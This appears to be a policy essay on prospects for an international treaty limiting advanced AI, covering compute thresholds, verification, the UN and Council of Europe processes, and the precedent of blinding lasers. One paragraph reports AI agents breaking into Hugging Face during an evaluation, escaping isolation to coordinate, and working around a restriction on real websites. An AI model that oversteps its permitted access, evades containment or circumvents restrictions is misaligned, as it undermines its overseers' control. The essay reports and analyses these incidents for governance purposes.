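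The Institute of International Law has no commission on AI. According to the Institute, its members set up new commissions on environmental law, freedom of navigation, food, and climate and investment in Rabat in 2025, and they will next meet in Spain in 2027. If they created an AI commission there, its resolution would probably not come before 2029. One of the Rabat resolutions could still help, because it concerns the regular meetings at which parties to environmental treaties can adjust technical limits without renegotiating the whole agreement. A treaty that set a numerical limit on AI would need a similar way to adjust it.

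Lawyers' associations have been quicker to adopt texts on AI where their members already had law to apply. The AIDP adopted four on crime, and AIPPI, an association of intellectual property specialists, adopted one on copyright in 2025. *Authorship's Future*, by the law firm S. Horowitz, summarises the AIPPI text. Losing control of an AI system doesn't belong to any established branch of law, which may be part of the reason no association has taken it up.

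### Where governments are talking

The only binding treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories, including all the G7 members, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the website of Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no new ratifications for September or November.

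Government delegations wrote the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, with companies, campaigners and academics as observers. The convention would do little about the most capable systems before their release, because it exempts research on systems not yet available for use unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence and lets states exclude national security.

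The UN has a wider membership and a looser process. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel, whose assessments must be "non-prescriptive" (Centre for International Law, *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law*, 2025). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). António Guterres, whose term as Secretary-General ends this month, named safety, "red lines", capacity and transparency as his priorities there (IISD). A few days earlier, he had told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

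The United States and China hold separate talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that they would hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that he gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

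The newest plan is from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said his government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has spoken of international principles, which suggests a political declaration rather than a treaty.

### A definition and a record of harm

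Defining what a treaty would ban looks hard. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and still disagree on a definition. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe how China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description, while most other states feared it would exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at practically every intellectual task, is even harder to define, because nobody has seen one and lawyers would have to define it by what it might be able to do.

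Drafters can avoid this by regulating how developers make a system. The arithmetic operations used to train a model can be counted, and the EU's AI regulation already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

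Such a numerical limit would go out of date. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance with language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who stayed at the limit could after four years match performance that would have taken 64 times as much computation at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and argue about it each time. Still, Bruun and colleagues think that disputes over the definition of autonomous weapons reflect states' interests in a broad or narrow instrument. If that is also true of AI, governments that wanted a limit could probably agree on a number, and the definition is a smaller obstacle than it looks.

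The evidence of harm from AI has become much stronger in the past year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The developers admitted these incidents or investigators with access documented them, so the evidence is better than campaigners usually have.

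But the companies contained these incidents, Anthropic described the impact of its own as minimal, and nobody died. A sceptical government can reply that they were familiar security failures. The UN panel reported that agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lag behind. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, it also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

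Doctors in the laser debate could show what a beam does to a retina without waiting for a war, but nobody can yet show in a laboratory that an escaped AI system would cause a catastrophe, or how. The 2026 incidents are good evidence for rules on testing, containment and reporting, but weaker evidence for a ban on training, because a government could accept everything METR found and conclude that the companies needed better security.

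### A sponsor, and the two countries that matter

Several governments could do for advanced AI what Sweden did on lasers. Britain will hold the G20 presidency, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, as its ambassador Thomas Schneider announced in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), but neither has offered to sponsor a binding limit on advanced AI. Most other governments have different priorities. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with few data centres may well see a limit on training as a rule that keeps it behind.

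The United States and China matter far more to a treaty on advanced AI than other countries do. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also describes advanced chips and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in these two countries. Nearly any treaty on advanced AI without them would be symbolic. But two governments can agree on a text much faster than 193, and three were enough to negotiate the nuclear test ban of 1963.

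Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in a binding limit. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. The newsletter Transformer reported in December that the two presidents had since talked about guardrails, and that members of the US Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills is law. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on incidents is plausible. A cap on training is much less plausible, because each government would have to trust the other to stop first or at the same time.

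If they did negotiate, they would probably work from their own drafts, as the nuclear powers did in 1963. The lawyers' associations would then have a smaller role, perhaps in turning a short bilateral agreement into one that other states could join.

### Inspecting training and reaching companies

The proposed ban on producing blinding lasers failed partly over inspections, but training a frontier model is easier to detect than building a laser. Training requires thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and buildings that use as much power as a town. The MIRI draft would require anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep them in monitored facilities. Each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running continuously would take about two years to reach the banned total.

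However, seeing a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. Companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers, and an inspector would have to tell the two apart without learning trade or military secrets. Developers can also spread training over several sites. The MIRI text concedes that new methods of development could weaken its scheme.

Past arms treaties have differed on inspection. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. The Soviet and American governments trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now, but in 1987 they agreed to let inspectors live next to each other's missile factories. The technology for checking AI training is less mature than the technology for counting missiles was then. But the 1987 example suggests that intrusive inspection depends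 at least as much on whether both sides want an agreement as on the technology.

The weakest of the five objections is that treaties bind states while private companies build the AI. The 1884 cable convention required governments to punish ship's captains, and the Outer Space Treaty made each state responsible for its private operators. An AI treaty could do the same for AI companies. Legislators would choose the penalties, and might borrow the AIDP's model for convicting a company that neglected its safeguards.

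The Council of Europe's convention shows how governments can soften such a duty. It applies in full to public authorities, but each party declares how it will deal with private actors. The EU chose to rely on its existing AI regulation, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures", according to *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Even the EU's choice may leave a gap. After the 2026 incidents, some lawyers argued that a research exemption puts the companies' internal testing outside EU law, The Next Web reported in October.

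Companies also now deal with governments directly. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in France in June. In October the Council of Europe signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). An international body can make such an agreement with a developer without waiting for its government, but the developer can choose not to renew it.

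### How long it has taken before

For each earlier case, the table shows the number of years from the first text by an expert body to the treaty, and then to the treaty's entry into force. Each figure is the difference between two calendar years, so it may be off by up to a year.

| Subject | First expert text | Treaty | In force | Years from text to treaty | Years from treaty to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
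| Submarine cables | 1879 | 1884 | 1888 | 5 | 4 |
| Radio | 1906 | 1906 | 1908 | Under 1 | 2 |
| Aircraft | 1906 | 1919 | 1922 | 13 | 3 |
| Bombing from the air | 1923 | 1977 | 1978 | 54 | 1 |
| Safety zones for civilians | 1934 | 1949 | 1950 | 15 | 1 |
| Outer space | 1960 | 1967 | 1967 | 7 | Under 1 |
| Blinding lasers | 1991 | 1995 | 1998 | 4 | 3 |
| Computer crime | 1994 | 2001 | 2004 | 7 | 3 |
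| Underwater heritage | 1994 | 2001 | 2009 | 7 | 8 |
| Pandemics | 2021 | 2025 | Not yet | 4 | |
| Space debris | 1994 | None | | 32 so far | |
| Cyber operations | 2013 | None | | 13 so far | |
| Autonomous weapons | 2021 | None | | 5 so far | |

For the nine treaties in force, the median time from the first expert text to a binding treaty is seven years. The radio treaty was the fastest, but experts had almost no influence on it. The fastest treaty that experts plausibly influenced was the one on blinding lasers, at four years. These figures make the experts' record look better than it is, because they leave out the subjects on which governments never concluded a treaty.

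The ILA committee's mandate runs until May 2029 and could be renewed for up to four more years. The association could next adopt a resolution from the committee at its 2028 conference. If it did, and governments then moved as fast as they did on lasers, a treaty would enter into force in about 2035.

Forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Its members put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported. These forecasts could easily be wrong, and the AI Futures Project had been much more cautious until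 that update. But they would have to be wrong by at least seven years for a treaty on the usual timetable to arrive first.

Governments can act faster when they are alarmed. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, government experts drafted a convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. States adopted it that September, and it entered into force in October. The drafters could work quickly partly because specialists at the International Atomic Energy Agency had finished nonbinding guidelines on the same subject the year before. However, the Agency is an intergovernmental body, unlike the ILA, and a duty to report accidents restricts a state much less than a limit on what it may build.

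This is probably the best argument for expert legal bodies to write something now, even if no government is asking for it. Drafting doesn't have to take long. The Institute of International Law went from a concept paper on epidemics to a resolution in under eighteen months.

### One rule, put through the laser process

The MIRI draft's central rule would bar any state from carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations or letting anyone under its jurisdiction do so. The rule is a good test of whether an organisation like the ICRC could shape a treaty on advanced AI by following the steps it took with lasers.

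The organisation would start with expert meetings and ask whether anyone was likely to make the technology. In 1989 the answer was uncertain. Companies have been training AI models above the proposed limit for years, judging by outside researchers' estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times that much computing power to train GPT-4 in 2022. The rule would therefore ban something already in wide use, as the landmine treaty did. The experts would then have to say how much harm to expect. They could agree with the UN panel that methods of control are lagging and still disagree about whether larger training runs make disaster more likely.

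The rule would then need a sponsor, and this is where it would most probably stall. Britain's compact has four themes, and a cap on training fits none of them. A government that wants the United States and China to take part has a strong reason to leave the cap out.

If a government proposed the cap anyway, other delegations would look for narrower wording. In 1995 the United States proposed banning lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and that wording made agreement possible because a weapon's purpose could be discovered. Norinco, for example, had stated its laser's purpose in a sales leaflet. The same wording would make the cap ineffective, because no company sets out to build a system that escapes control. Loss of control would be a side effect of making a system more capable, and the laser protocol does not cover blinding that is a side effect.

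Delegations that preferred to keep a numerical limit would bargain over its size, as the laser negotiators did over the threshold for blindness. Each government would want a limit above the largest training run its own companies had completed or planned. A limit of 10²⁴ might become 10²⁷ or more, which would restrict nobody for some time.

The MIRI rule's cap on training is a production ban, so its hardest objection would be the one that defeated the proposed ban on producing laser weapons. The delegates in Vienna dropped that ban but kept bans on use and transfer. The MIRI rule would prohibit nothing without its limit on production and the inspections that go with it.

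The text that survived negotiation would probably resemble Article 2 of the laser protocol. It would likely oblige states to take "all feasible precautions" to keep the most capable AI systems under human control, have them tested before release, and notify other parties of serious incidents. The American government already runs a voluntary scheme for access before release and has agreed with China on a channel for incidents, so it could accept most of this without giving up much. The result would be a real treaty, and the notification duty would be new law, but the people who drafted the original would have good reason to regard it as a defeat.

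A review of frontier AI is unlikely to end the way the Pentagon's review of its lasers did as long as both governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. That could change if an accident frightened both governments, or if someone convincingly demonstrated how to verify a halt.

### The scientists' route

AI scientists have worked much faster than the lawyers' associations. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists a statement from a meeting at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 and another on "red lines" from a two-day meeting of leading Chinese and Western researchers, among others, in Beijing in March 2024. The Beijing participants agreed, among other things, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations launched the Global Call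 for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, a deadline that is about to pass. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

Scientists fit Haas's theory of expert influence better than lawyers do, though they only partly share beliefs about cause and effect, since well-known researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The nuclear test ban is also a precedent of sorts for scientists shaping a treaty.

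Their statements are much harder to turn into law. A delegate cannot put "no AI should improve itself without approval" into a treaty without saying whose approval counts, for which changes, and how often. The distinction between AI improving itself and people using AI for research may also be blurring already. The AI Futures Project's main evidence for its forecast is an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one laboratory, where staff presumably approve of the help.

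The MIRI draft answers that kind of question with thresholds, definitions and inspections, and no lawyers' association has produced anything as concrete on the subject. But MIRI wants to halt development, so a government that disagrees can dismiss the draft as campaigning. MIRI also admits that the political will for it does not exist. The ICRC also wanted a ban on blinding lasers, but it had a mandate from states and consulted officials before proposing a rule. The ILA has no such mandate, though its branches let lawyers in dozens of countries object to a draft before it is final. That would make a text harder to dismiss, but probably also weaker.

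In the laser case, one organisation gathered the evidence, drafted the rule and lobbied for it. On advanced AI, these jobs are split among different people. The UN panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, both supported the red lines call as individuals, but as co-chairs they declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty but have no government to present it. Some members of the ILA's committee have taken part in treaty negotiations, but the committee has not yet given them a rule on advanced AI to draft.
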